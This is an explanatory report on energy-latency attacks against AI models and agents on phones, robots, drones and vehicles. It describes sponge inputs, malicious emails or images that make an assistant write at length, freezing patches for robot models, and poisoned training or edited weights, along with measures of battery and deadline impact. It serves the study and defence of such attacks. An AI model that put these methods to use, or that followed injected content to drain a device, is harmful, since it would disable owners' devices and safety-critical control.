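# Energy and latency attacks on AI agents that run on edge devices

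## What edge agents are and how an input can exhaust them

An energy-latency attack makes an AI model use far more energy or time on an input than it needs for ordinary inputs of the same kind. The consequences can be worst on edge devices, such as phones, drones, vehicle computers, wearables and smart sensors, which run models close to where their data arise and have little power, memory and cooling to spare. In a data centre, such an input means a larger electricity bill or a longer queue. On a phone, it drains charge that the owner cannot replace before finding a socket, and on a robot, it may delay the answer until it is too late to act.

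Running a trained model to get a result is called inference. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which engineers train a model elsewhere, often on a large server, compress it, and install it on an edge device that then works without contacting the cloud. Developers do this for privacy, speed and to save bandwidth. The paper's examples range from language models inside a web browser to vehicle software that detects pedestrians and counts passengers.

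An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly observes, decides and acts. For example, when a phone's owner asks its assistant to copy a train time from an email into the calendar, the model reads the request, calls the email search, reads the results and writes a calendar entry. Each of these turns runs the model again. A camera-guided robot arm runs the same loop faster and with less text. The model receives a camera frame and outputs a small movement of the gripper, and the next frame shows the result. In both cases, every turn takes in new material from the outside world, some of it from people the owner has never met.

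Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy, measured in joules, is power multiplied by time, so a chip that draws 5 watts for 2 seconds uses 10 joules. An input can therefore increase energy use by making the chip draw more power, run longer, or both. Latency is the time from input to result. A deadline is the latest time at which the result is still useful or safe, and slack is the time between finishing and the deadline. If the robot arm needs a new command every 100 milliseconds and its model takes 60, the slack is 40 milliseconds. If an input makes the model take 130 milliseconds, the slack is minus 30 milliseconds, and even a correct command arrives too late.

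### From sleep deprivation to sponge examples

Concern about battery-draining attacks predates concern about neural networks. *The Resurrecting Duckling* (Stajano and Anderson, 1999) considers a small wireless thermometer that answers requests from nearby machines and sleeps most of the time to save its battery. An attacker can drain the battery by keeping the thermometer awake with otherwise legitimate requests. Stajano and Anderson called this "sleep deprivation torture" and thought it much more powerful than overloading a processor, because once the battery is empty, the victim stays disabled even after the attacker leaves.

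In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Battery-powered Mobile Computers* (2004), Martin, Hsiao and colleagues built such attacks and measured the power they drew from a laptop and two handheld computers. Repeated logins with a wrong password raised average power by about 15% on the laptop and 30% on a Compaq iPAQ handheld. A malicious program that kept reading and writing memory more than doubled the laptop's power draw from its idle level. The attack closest to the subject of this report used an animated image made of identical frames, which looked like a still picture. It required no stream of requests and no change to the machine. Displaying the image took 18.4 watts on the laptop, against 10.2 for a real still, and 1.15 watts on the handheld, against 0.43. The viewer worked as its programmers intended, but the repeated frames kept it busy. Martin and colleagues judged this the hardest of their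 attacks to defend against.

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. They observed that a network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. Part of the difference arises because some hardware skips multiplications by zero, so an input that produces few zeros inside the network saves less work. The rest comes from models that take more steps for some inputs than for others. Even a typing error can add steps. With common English vocabularies, a translation model splits "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens (the pieces of text that it processes), but splits "Athazagoraphpbia" into seven. It splits a string of the same length, sixteen characters, with a slash after every letter into sixteen tokens. Shumailov and colleagues searched for inputs that need especially large amounts of time and energy,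 and called them sponge examples. On language models these often needed thirty times as much as normal, but on image models the increase was far smaller.

### What counts as an energy-latency attack

Researchers have not settled on a name for these attacks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists "sponge attack", "slowdown attack" and several others. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, counts them as one of eleven major types of attack on AI and matches them to an entry in the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST.

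Flooding a device with requests, as Martin did with failed logins, also aims to exhaust it. A flood relies on volume, so an operator can blunt it by limiting the number or size of each sender's requests. An energy-latency attack can consist of one well-formed input of ordinary size, which passes both limits. Martin's animated picture likewise did not rely on a flood of requests. Gu and colleagues compare energy-latency attacks to older attacks on conventional software, such as a short piece of text that makes a pattern-matching routine run an enormous search.

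Most research on attacking neural networks is about causing wrong answers, such as making a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Energy-latency attacks target availability, which means whether the device keeps running and produces its result in time. Attackers often want the answer to stay the same, because a monitor that checks only accuracy then won't detect the attack. Other attacks change the answer by making the model ramble or lose track of its task. An attack that causes a wrong answer and also makes the model use ten times the energy belongs to both groups.

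Some inputs require a lot of computation even when no attacker is involved. A vehicle's object detector has more to process at a crowded junction than on an empty road, and a hard question may need a long answer. An attack input resembles an ordinary one in size and in what it requests, but makes the model do much more work. Both kinds of input drain the battery. A device that fails on a maliciously crafted scene may also fail on a naturally crowded one, which is one reason its worst case matters even where attackers are rare.

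An attack can also stop a robot from moving without slowing its computer. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and produce robot movements, commonly as tokens. In some of these models, a particular token ends the sequence of movements; in another, a special token means "do nothing". They altered the image slightly so that the model would produce that token whatever the instruction. Their method alternates between replacing words in the instruction with synonyms to make the robot as hard to freeze as possible, and adjusting the image until it freezes the robot even with those instructions. Across three models and four sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the altered images froze the robot 76.2% of the time on average, from 59.8% on the model π0 to 95.4% on OpenVLA. Random noise of the same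 strength froze it 8.3% of the time on OpenVLA and never on the other two.

None of this demonstrates extra computation, and a model that ends its output at once should do less work than usual. Gu and colleagues therefore classify *FreezeVLA* as denial of action, which they treat as related to energy-latency attacks but separate from them. That seems right, because the remedies differ. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a patch of text in the robot's view is meant to make its model write at length before the robot can act. The two robots would look alike to a bystander, but a limit on output length would shorten the delay caused by overthinking and do nothing against *FreezeVLA*.

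### Measuring the extra cost

The usual measure is the amplification factor, the cost of the attacked input divided by the cost of a comparable ordinary one. Gu and colleagues write it as

$$AF_M(x') = \frac{M(x')}{\operatorname{median}_{x \in B(x')} M(x)}$$

where *x′* is the attacked input, *M* is whatever one measures (joules, milliseconds, tokens), and *B(x′)* is a set of ordinary inputs that match the attacked one. Matching means the same model with the same settings on the same hardware under the same load, and a similar task. When the attacker started from a real photograph, the clean photograph itself serves as the denominator.

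Unless the attacked and ordinary inputs are matched, the ratio can take almost any value. If a phone assistant writes 400 tokens about a doctored photograph and 100 about the clean version, the ratio is 4. Comparing the 400 tokens with a two-token reply to a yes-or-no question gives a ratio of 200, nearly all of which comes from the difference between the questions. Gu and colleagues add that nobody may choose the ordinary inputs by looking at how long the attacked one took, since the attack would then influence the baseline it is measured against. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined, and they recommend reporting the absolute increase instead. If the baseline is very small but not zero, they want it stated, because a huge ratio may reflect only a tiny denominator.

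The 2004 paper shows how much the baseline matters. Martin and colleagues give battery life, relative to a device that never wakes, as 1/(1 − *D* + *RD*), where *D* is the share of time the device is awake and *R* is its active power divided by its sleeping power. Published values of *R* for handhelds of the time ran from 30 to 280, and from these they concluded that an attacker who keeps the device awake could cut battery life by a factor of 30 to 280. That comparison treats the owner's own use as negligible. The paper also cites a figure for ordinary use, ten sessions of about 30 seconds a day, or *D* = 0.0035. With that in the formula the range becomes roughly 27 to 142, so at the top end half of the claimed effect disappears. (Both ranges are calculations from power figures. Nobody ran a battery flat to get them, and the laptops in the same laboratory had an *R* of only 2 to 4.)

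The factor by which an attack increases one quantity also cannot be assumed to apply to another. For example, ten times as many internal operations may take much less than ten times as long if the chip was waiting for memory anyway.

### How an attack reaches the device

The delivery channel is the route an attacker uses to trigger a computation, and it is separate from what makes that computation slow or energy-intensive. The table lists the main channels, adapted from the survey by Gu and colleagues.

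| Delivery channel | What the attacker controls | Example on an edge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sensor input | The image, sound or laser scan after capture | Malicious software edits camera frames on their way to the model |
| Object in the scene | Something the sensor records | A printed patch, a projected pattern, a sticker on the lens |
| Prompt | Text or an image sent to the model | A request that makes the phone assistant write at length |
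| Retrieved or tool content | Material the agent reads while working | An email or web page that the assistant opens during a search |
| Message from another machine | Data from a vehicle or another agent | False objects in the data that cars share with each other |
| Poisoned training | Training samples or the training process | An outside contractor delivers a model that is costly to run |
| Altered weights | The numbers inside the finished model | Someone edits a model file or flips bits in memory |

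These channels differ greatly in what they require of an attacker and in how long the effect lasts. A patch on a wall works only while the camera can see it, but tampering with training lasts as long as the model does. The attack in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) raised energy use and latency for every input, and the attacker needed to control only a few of the training updates. An attacker could gain that control when a company outsources training or when many devices train a shared model together. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes a later method, *SkipSponge*, which changes the weights of a finished model without interfering in its training. In such cases the inputs are ordinary, so inspecting them does not reveal the attack.

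Live video is harder to attack because computing a new disturbance for each frame takes longer than the frame lasts. *VidDoS* (Tang et al., 2026) argues that an attack on a real-time system therefore needs a single pattern, prepared in advance, that works on whatever the camera shows.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's design and weights and can calculate which small change to the input most increases energy use or latency. A grey-box attacker knows the design but not the exact weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the results, for instance by timing the replies. Shumailov and colleagues also consider a blind attacker, who cannot observe the target's responses and must reuse sponge examples found on another model, hoping they also work on the target.

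Attackers who know less about the model have to do more work. Black-box searches typically evolve candidate inputs over generations, keeping those that use the most energy or time. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), another survey, points out that this can take prohibitively long, partly because the target slows down as the search succeeds. Even so, these attacks now need little feedback. *ChronoPatch* (2026) uses only the length of each reply, and with a patch covering 5% of the image it raised latency by up to 293% and GPU energy by up to 250% (factors of about 3.9 and 3.5) on vision-language models. It studies an online service, so the percentages do not carry over to a phone.

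White-box access may be relatively easy to get at the edge. Many mobile models come from public repositories, where an attacker can download the same file as the developer. Even a proprietary model is stored in a product that anyone can buy. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that theft of models and related intellectual property accounts for about a quarter of the research on attacking on-device AI.

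### From a costly input to a failed device

The argument that such an input can disable an edge agent has four premises:

1. The cost of running the model depends on its input.
2. An outsider can steer that input, or the model itself, toward high cost.
3. The increase exceeds the device's margin of energy or time.
4. No limit stops the computation first.

If all four conditions hold, the battery runs down early or the answer comes too late. If any one fails, the attack may do little more than waste some electricity.

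The first premise is false for some systems. An image classifier that runs the same layers for every picture, on a chip that does not skip zeros, uses nearly the same time and energy each time. Where a model does vary its effort, researchers have plenty of evidence for the first two premises, because most experiments compare a model's energy use or latency with and without an attack. The third premise concerns the rest of the device. Gu and colleagues complain that most studies, and the two surveys nearest to theirs, consider only the model, although the same slowdown can be harmless on one system and catastrophic on another, depending on the system's slack and the slowed component's share of the total time.

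The fourth depends partly on settings. A phone assistant with a strict limit on output length will stop writing when it reaches the limit, even if a malicious email contains instructions to continue. This keeps the attack from draining the battery, but the owner gets a truncated answer. Similarly, a robot that drops a late camera frame stays on schedule but has to move without that frame.

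## When extra computation shortens battery life

Battery life is the energy stored in the battery divided by the average power the device draws. An input that triggers extra computation shortens battery life only by raising that average, so the damage depends heavily on what else the battery is powering. On a drone, the motors may draw so much more power than the computer that quadrupling the model's power use barely changes the flight time.

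### The battery-life formula

Suppose a battery holds *C* watt-hours, where one watt-hour is the energy that one watt supplies in an hour (3,600 joules). The device draws a baseline power *P₀* for everything except inference, such as its sensors, radio and screen. It also runs *r* inferences an hour, and each adds *e* watt-hours. Its battery life in hours is

$$T = \frac{C}{P_0 + re}$$

An attack that multiplies the energy per inference by *A* adds *re*(*A* − 1) to the average power. If *g* is the share of ordinary average power that goes to inference, so that *g* = *re*/(*P₀* + *re*), then

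$$T_{\text{attack}} = \frac{C}{P_0 + rAe} = \frac{T}{1 + g(A-1)}$$

A 10 watt-hour battery normally lasts 50 hours in a device that draws 0.2 watts. If half of that power goes to inference, an attack that quadruples the energy used per inference raises the total draw by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and the battery lasts 20 hours. If inference takes only a tenth of the power, the same attack raises the draw by a factor of 1.3, and the battery lasts about 38 hours.

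The factor *A* must refer to the energy of inference alone. A ratio measured on the whole device while the model runs already includes the baseline, so putting it into the formula can count the baseline twice and understate the attack's effect.

Many attacks are active only part of the time. If an attack affects a share *f* of the inferences and the device keeps to its schedule, the divisor becomes 1 + *fg*(*A* − 1). For a poisoned model, *f* = 1 from the day the owner installs it. In the first example, an attack on a tenth of the inferences leaves about 43 of the original 50 hours. Each hour under attack uses as much charge as two and a half ordinary hours, so a single three-hour exposure to a malicious sign shortens battery life by four and a half hours.

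When *g* is small, an attack can multiply the energy per inference and still barely shorten battery life. On chips whose energy use follows the network's activity, the strongest attack in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* multiplies the estimated energy per inference by about 2.5, which adds 13 millijoules. At one inference a second, that would cut the 50-hour device's battery life to about 47 hours. The paper's more practical attack, a fixed pattern that works on every input, adds 0.8 millijoules and would shorten the original 50 hours by about twelve minutes.

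Real batteries can run out somewhat sooner than the formula predicts, because they deliver less of their stored energy at a higher current. *FM-CAC* (Yang, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026), a system that manages the batteries of devices such as security cameras, models this with Peukert's law. It multiplies the energy drawn by (*i*/*i*<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, where *i* is the current, *i*<sub>ref</sub> is a reference current for the battery, and *k* is an exponent greater than 1. With *k* = 1.1 and the ordinary current as the reference, a battery under an attack that raises the average current 2.5 times would last about 18 hours instead of the 20 that the formula predicts.

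### Devices that sleep and devices that never stop

The formula assumes that the number of inferences per hour stays the same, which is realistic for a device that works on a schedule and sleeps in between. For example, a wildlife camera might wake every ten seconds and take one second to analyse a picture. If an attack stretches the analysis to four seconds, the camera sleeps for six seconds instead of nine, and all the extra computation adds to the battery drain.

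This attack can increase the camera's average power only up to a point. Once the analysis takes ten seconds, the camera never sleeps, and a longer analysis can only delay or prevent the next picture. In general, if a device normally spends a fraction *D* of its time on inference, an attack that only lengthens each inference can multiply its average inference power by at most 1/*D*.

Extra computation does not shorten the battery life of a device that already computes without pause. Consider a security camera that starts on a new frame as soon as it finishes the last one. An attack that doubles the time per frame doubles the energy per frame but halves the number of frames the camera examines per hour. The camera therefore uses the same energy per hour, and its battery lasts as long as before.

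The amplification factor is the product *A* = *A*<sub>power</sub> × *A*<sub>time</sub>, where *A*<sub>power</sub> is the increase in the model's power draw while it runs and *A*<sub>time</sub> is the increase in how long it runs. Both factors shorten battery life on the sleeping device, up to the ceiling, but only *A*<sub>power</sub> does on the busy device. An input that makes a language model write a longer answer mostly raises *A*<sub>time</sub>, so it threatens devices that would otherwise be asleep. An input that defeats a chip's power-saving shortcuts can raise *A*<sub>power</sub> and so drain a busy device faster too.

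Extra computation can still harm the busy camera's owner if the camera has a fixed amount of work to do. If it has to inspect a thousand solar panels before it can return to its charger, doubling the time per panel doubles the energy for the job. The battery drains no faster than before, so a camera that only has to keep watch for eight hours is unaffected. Agents often resemble the camera inspecting panels. A phone assistant is idle until someone gives it a task, then computes more or less continuously until it finishes, so a longer task leaves less idle time.

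The gap between a device's working and idle power limits how much an attacker can shorten its battery life. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, draws about 2.5 watts when idle and at least 5.3 watts during sustained inference. If the board runs inference for a tenth of the time at 5.3 watts, it averages about 2.8 watts. An attacker who keeps it constantly busy at that power can cut its battery life by at most a factor of 1.9. The board is a poor target for this kind of attack largely because it draws so much power when idle. Battery life can fall much further on a sensor that uses almost no power when asleep, as it could on the handhelds in the 2004 calculations by Martin and colleagues.

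### What a language model costs on real devices

*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal et al., 2026) measured how four devices perform under sustained use. The benchmark involved no attacker, but its workload resembles one that an attacker might want to cause. Each device ran the same small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, compressed to about four bits per weight. A 258-token prompt asked for a detailed essay on consciousness. Each device generated the essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs, in a room at about 22 °C. The model always chose the most probable next token, so the essay's length was nearly constant on each device, though it differed between devices.

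| Device | Tokens per essay | Tokens per second | Average power | Battery used by 20 essays | Effect of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with RTX 4050 graphics chip | 1,789 | 131.7, steady | 34.1 W, graphics chip only | 12% | 55 °C rising to 70 °C, no throttling |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 819 | 40.5 at peak, 23.7 at the end | Not available | 5% | Slowed from the third essay |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 646 | 12.2 at peak, about 10.4 later | 1.59 W, screen off | 7% | Graphics clock fell from 1,000 to 720–770 MHz |
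| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 564 | 6.9, steady | 1.87 W, reported as whole system | Not reported | About 58 °C, no throttling |

The Hailo-10H is a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed to run neural networks. Its speed varied the least of any device, by 0.04%, but it took 82 seconds to write its essay.

The power figures do not support a ranking of the devices by efficiency. Tummalapalli and colleagues point out that they measured the graphics chip on the laptop and read the battery's own gauge on the Galaxy, while Apple gives apps no power reading. The Raspberry Pi figure also looks too low. It is supposed to cover the whole system, yet it is below the 3.5 watts or so that the paper's own hardware table gives for the same system at idle, and a working system should not draw less than an idle one. In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) put a power meter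 on the board's supply line and found an average of 6.7 watts for a Raspberry Pi 5 with the same accelerator under sustained load. They ran a different model, so the two results need not match. If the true figure was near 6.7 watts, each token used almost 1 joule, not the reported 0.27.

The battery percentages are coarse, but they allow a rough estimate of how many tokens an attack would need. The iPhone generated about 16,000 tokens on 5% of its charge. At that rate, an input that makes the assistant generate 2,000 unnecessary tokens uses about 0.6% of the battery, which few owners would notice. Emptying the battery would take roughly 330,000 tokens, or almost four hours of generation at the phone's slower speed. A larger model would drain the battery sooner because it uses more energy per token, but with a model of this size, the attacker needs an input that the phone processes repeatedly.

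The laptop would empty much faster. It lost 12% in about six minutes, which points to less than an hour of continuous use. (The paper estimates two to three hours, which does not fit its own measurement.)

A longer answer also doesn't raise energy use in exact proportion to its length. Liao and colleagues separate the energy of a request into a fixed part, which covers reading the prompt and any image, and a part that grows with each token written. If the fixed part is *α*, each output token costs *β*, and an attack lengthens the answer from *N* to *N′* tokens, the amplification factor is

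$$A = \frac{\alpha + \beta N'}{\alpha + \beta N}$$

*A* can be well below *N′*/*N* for very short answers, because the fixed part dominates, but it comes close to that ratio for longer ones. Liao and colleagues found that a vision-language model writing about an image uses far more energy to generate an answer of typical length than to process the image. They also compared the Raspberry Pi's NPU with the graphics chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. The Jetson used less energy for answers shorter than about 40 tokens, and the Raspberry Pi used less for longer ones. A designer who picks the Jetson because the robot only needs short answers loses that advantage if an attacker can make the answers long.

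### How heat turns an energy problem into a delay

Nearly all the electrical energy a processor uses becomes heat. When the chip gets too hot, the device lowers the chip's clock frequency, which reduces both heat and speed. This is called thermal throttling, and *Play It Cool* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2022) warns that it can dramatically increase inference latency on phones. An attack on energy can therefore become an attack on latency, slowing even ordinary inputs that arrive after the device has heated up.

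The iPhone in the benchmark slowed down after its first two essays, which took about 45 seconds to write. From the third essay onwards it averaged 25 tokens per second, against a peak of 40. The same 819-token essay took 20 seconds at best and about 35 near the end. The one-second pauses were too short for the phone to recover. *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets* (2024) likewise found that a few consecutive runs slowed the processor on a Xiaomi 14, and that long prompts heated the phone faster than short ones.

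A small difference in power can determine whether a device throttles. *Hot Pixels* (2023) compared two programs on a Pixel 6 Pro, one that repeatedly added integers and one that added decimal numbers. The integer program drew slightly more power and throttled after 643 seconds, while the decimal program ran for the full 1,000 seconds without throttling. An attack with a modest amplification factor could therefore be enough to cause throttling on a device that already runs close to its temperature limit.

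Heat also spreads to parts of the chip that the model does not use. In *ThermE* (2026), each degree of warming in the graphics processor raised the main processor's temperature by 0.86 degrees. A language model running on the graphics processor can therefore use up the thermal margin that navigation or control software on the main processor needs. In the same experiments, the built-in throttling started only after most of that margin was gone.

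The effect of throttling on the battery is less clear. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) argues that throttling can increase the total drain, because the slower device takes longer and consumes power throughout. The Galaxy showed the opposite over its 20 essays. Its power fell from 1.93 to 1.22 watts as it slowed down, and the last essay used less energy per token than average. The two results are compatible because a lower clock frequency usually lets a chip work at a lower voltage, which saves energy on each operation, while the longer running time adds baseline consumption. The Galaxy's baseline was small because its screen was off. With the screen on, throttling might well have increased the total drain.

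Cooling and the choice of processor matter as much as the workload. Liao and colleagues ran 30-minute sessions on a fan-cooled Raspberry Pi 5. When the main processor ran the model, the processor began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes, and text generation then slowed by about 24%. The board never throttled when the NPU ran the model.

An attacker could plausibly cause throttling, particularly on a phone that normally sits idle between short answers. On a device that already runs at full power all day, an input that only takes longer to process adds no heat. No published experiment appears to have shown a crafted input causing throttling that ordinary inputs would not.

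*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether an attack causes extra throttling. It reports an experiment in which clean and poisoned image classifiers ran continuously on two phones. On the newer phone, which had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip, the clean model drew about 9.3 watts at first and later settled at 6.3. The paper considers some throttling unavoidable. The most strongly poisoned model settled at 7.1 watts but finished the same work in 2,033 seconds, compared with 2,229 for the clean model. Extra throttling would probably have made it slower. The effect on the battery is also uncertain, because the battery indicator fell by 21% with the poisoned model and 16% with the clean one, but the recorded current, voltage and time imply that their energy use differed by only about 2%.

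Other researchers have caused throttling deliberately. Duchatellier, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Thermal Attacks on Edge Platforms*, simulated an attack on a Raspberry Pi 4 with a stress-testing program. Power more than doubled, and the board took four minutes to cool down after the four-minute stress test ended. An attacker would already need to be able to run programs on the device. *MATTER* (2024) reduced the performance of mobile chips by up to 73% without heating them, by sending false temperature readings to the part of the system that controls throttling. This requires malicious code in the operating system or a tampered chip, which is far more access than an attacker gets from a printed sign or a malicious email.

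## When a slower model misses a deadline

A delay caused by heat or a crafted input matters only if the model's result is needed by a certain time. A phone that sorts photographs overnight can take twice as long without its owner noticing, but a vehicle computer that looks for pedestrians has to finish early enough for the driver to react or the brakes to be applied.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

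Engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of a late result. A deadline is hard if a late result is dangerous. *Real-Time scheduling* (Lipari and Palopoli, 2015) gives the example of a car's electronic brakes, which must respond within a maximum delay after the driver presses the pedal. A deadline is firm if a late result is useless but an occasional miss does little harm. For example, a robot arm that removes faulty parts from a conveyor belt cannot use a result that arrives after the part has gone past, but a worker further down the line can remove the occasional part it misses. A deadline is soft if a late result still has some value. For example, a phone assistant that takes four seconds instead of two annoys its owner but still answers the question.

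The same model can have different kinds of deadline depending on its use. An object detector has a hard deadline when it triggers emergency braking and a soft one when it counts cars for a traffic survey.

The deadline's length is also partly a choice. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-driving cars have no universal deadline for perception, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance, the sensors and the control software. The paper uses a 50-millisecond deadline for its camera system because the system already took longer than the common 33 milliseconds without any attack. A published count of missed deadlines is therefore hard to interpret unless the deadline is also reported.

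### Measuring lateness

Tardiness is how long after its deadline a result arrives. If a computation finishes at time *c* and its deadline is *d*, then

$$\text{tardiness} = \max(0,\; c - d)$$

A result that arrives 10 milliseconds early has a tardiness of zero, so early results don't offset late ones in the average tardiness. The deadline-miss rate is the share of results that arrive late. Because a well-designed system normally misses almost no deadlines, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute increase in this rate rather than a ratio.

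The miss rate doesn't show whether the missed deadlines are consecutive. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, processes 20 camera frames per second and discards late results. Over ten seconds it misses 20 of its 200 deadlines, a rate of 10%. If the misses are evenly spread, the car never travels more than 3 metres between fresh results. If they are all consecutive, it travels more than 30 metres without one.

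Designers who care about such runs can use the "weakly-hard" model, which *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes. The model limits how many deadlines a task may miss within a given number of consecutive periods. A limit of one miss in any ten periods permits the evenly spread misses but rules out the run of 20.

Runs of misses are especially dangerous in a control loop, such as the one that keeps a drone level. When a new command is late, the motors commonly repeat the previous one. Lipari and Palopoli warn that too many misses, or too many in a row, can make the system impossible to control. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) checks whether a system stays stable by calculating how a repeating pattern of met and missed deadlines changes its state. The system is stable if disturbances die out as the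 pattern repeats (formally, if all eigenvalues of the matrix for one repetition lie inside the unit circle).

As a simplified example, suppose each timely command halves a drone's tilt, and each missed one lets the tilt grow by half. If every second command is late, the tilt shrinks by a quarter every two periods (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), so the drone recovers despite a miss rate of 50%. Five misses followed by five timely commands give the same miss rate and the same tilt after ten periods. But after the fifth miss, the tilt is 7.6 times its starting value, and the drone may already have crashed.

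### How much slowdown a pipeline can absorb

Most edge systems pass each input through several steps. For example, a camera frame might go through an object detector and then a tracker, which links detected objects from one frame to the next. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for what happens when an attack slows one of these steps.

Let the whole pipeline ordinarily take time *T*, and let the attacked component take a share *f* of it. The component then takes *fT* and everything else takes (1 − *f*)*T*. If the attack multiplies the component's time by *A*, the new total is

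$$(1-f)T + AfT = T\,[1 + f(A-1)]$$

so the end-to-end factor is 1 + *f*(*A* − 1). This has the same form as the battery formula, with a share of time in place of a share of power. The pipeline misses its deadline *D* when the new total exceeds *D*, which happens when

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

For example, a pipeline might take 40 milliseconds and have a deadline of 50. If its tracker takes 3.2 of those 40 milliseconds, then *f* = 0.08 and the threshold is 1 + 0.25/0.08, or about 4.1. The pipeline has 10 milliseconds of slack, so the tracker can take up to 13.2 milliseconds, about 4.1 times its usual 3.2, and an attack that triples the tracker's time doesn't cause a missed deadline.

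The threshold depends heavily on the component's share and the deadline. The table gives the slowdown a component can reach before the same 40-millisecond pipeline misses its deadline.

| Ordinary time of the attacked component | Share of the pipeline | Deadline 44 ms | Deadline 50 ms | Deadline 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 ms | 8% | 2.3 times | 4.1 times | 19.8 times |
| 10 ms | 25% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 7.0 times |
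| 20 ms | 50% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 4.0 times |
| 36 ms | 90% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |

The amplification factor alone therefore doesn't determine whether an attack causes a missed deadline. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that slowed tracking by an average factor of 454 but the whole camera pipeline by only 28. Gu and colleagues find this consistent with tracking ordinarily taking a few per cent of the pipeline's running time. An attack needs far less amplification on a robot whose single large model does nearly all the computing. The robot arm from the introduction, with a 60-millisecond model and a 100-millisecond deadline, is late once the model slows by a factor of 1.7.

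A pipeline with enough slack can slow down measurably without missing a deadline. In *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a faint change to the image made one pipeline 1.47 times slower, but 99% of its frames still finished within about 10 milliseconds, well inside the 33-millisecond deadline.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the steps run one after another and that the attack changes nothing except the one component. Neither is always true.

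Many systems overlap their steps, so the detector starts on the next frame while the tracker is still working on the last one. In the example, the detector and other steps take 36.8 milliseconds, so the system can produce a result every 36.8 milliseconds as long as the tracker takes no longer than that. The tracker could slow by a factor of 11.5 before results came less often, but each result would then be more than 73 milliseconds old. The system would still miss a deadline for the age of a result at the original threshold of 4.1, but it would meet a requirement for one result every 50 milliseconds until the tracker slowed by a factor of almost 16. *TrackFlood* therefore cautions that its measurements, taken with the steps running in sequence, give neither an upper nor a lower bound for systems that overlap them.

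An attack can also slow other parts of the pipeline. *TrackShield* measured a system very close to the worked example, on a Jetson AGX Orin computer. In a test with part of the defence switched on, the attack slowed the tracker by a factor of only 3.9, yet about 80% of frames took longer than 50 milliseconds. The formula gives an end-to-end slowdown of about 1.23 times, but the measured slowdown was 1.30 times. The remaining steps had apparently slowed by two or three milliseconds, enough to use up the slack. Designers should therefore treat the threshold as an estimate and leave a margin below it.

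### Ceilings, timeouts and backlogs

Even when the formula holds, an attack may be unable to reach the threshold. A language model that usually writes 100 tokens and has a limit of 400 can take only about four times as long to write its answer, whatever the prompt. If missing the deadline requires a sixfold slowdown, the attack fails. Object detectors also have a maximum number of candidate boxes. Gu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues, which concluded that removing overlapping boxes on a graphics chip could not exceed time budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds at any number of boxes the tested detectors could produce. On an ordinary processor, one of the detectors could reach two seconds.

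A timeout prevents a late answer by stopping the computation, which leaves the system with a partial answer or none. A miss rate that counts only finished results can then look excellent. Gu and colleagues give the example of *AESOP*, an attack on chains of several models. Limits on buffers and similar measures caused the system either to process far fewer inputs or to discard 96.7% of its data.

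A backlog can make the delay last longer than the attack. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds, and an attack raises the processing time from 40 milliseconds to 60. If the system processes every frame in order, the delay grows by 10 milliseconds per frame. After 20 frames, the latest result is 200 milliseconds past its deadline. When the attack stops, the system recovers only 10 milliseconds per frame, so the next 19 results are late too. A system that skips to the newest frame avoids this growing delay.

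A component's memory can also carry extra work into later frames. Trackers keep objects in memory after they disappear from view, in case they come back. If an attack makes the detector report objects that don't exist, the tracker has to compare every new detection with a growing list of false ones. Limiting the number of detections in each frame doesn't clear that list. For such components, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the backlog, the longest run of missed deadlines and the recovery time.

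### When other tasks share the processor

On an edge device, the attacked model often shares a processor with software that the attacker cannot reach. Lipari and Palopoli give an example with three tasks on one processor. The first needs 1 unit of time in every 4, the second needs 2 in every 5, and the third needs 2 in every 6. Each must finish before its next turn, and the processor always runs the task with the nearest deadline. Together they use

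$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2}{5} + \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.98$$

of the processor's time, and all three meet their deadlines. If the first task starts taking 2 units, the total rises to about 1.23, which is more than the processor has. In their example, the first task overruns three times in a row, and all three tasks miss deadlines. If the first task were a vision model and the third controlled the wheels, an attack on the camera could make the steering late. Stopping the third overrun would not fully repair the damage, because the first task would still miss its next deadline.

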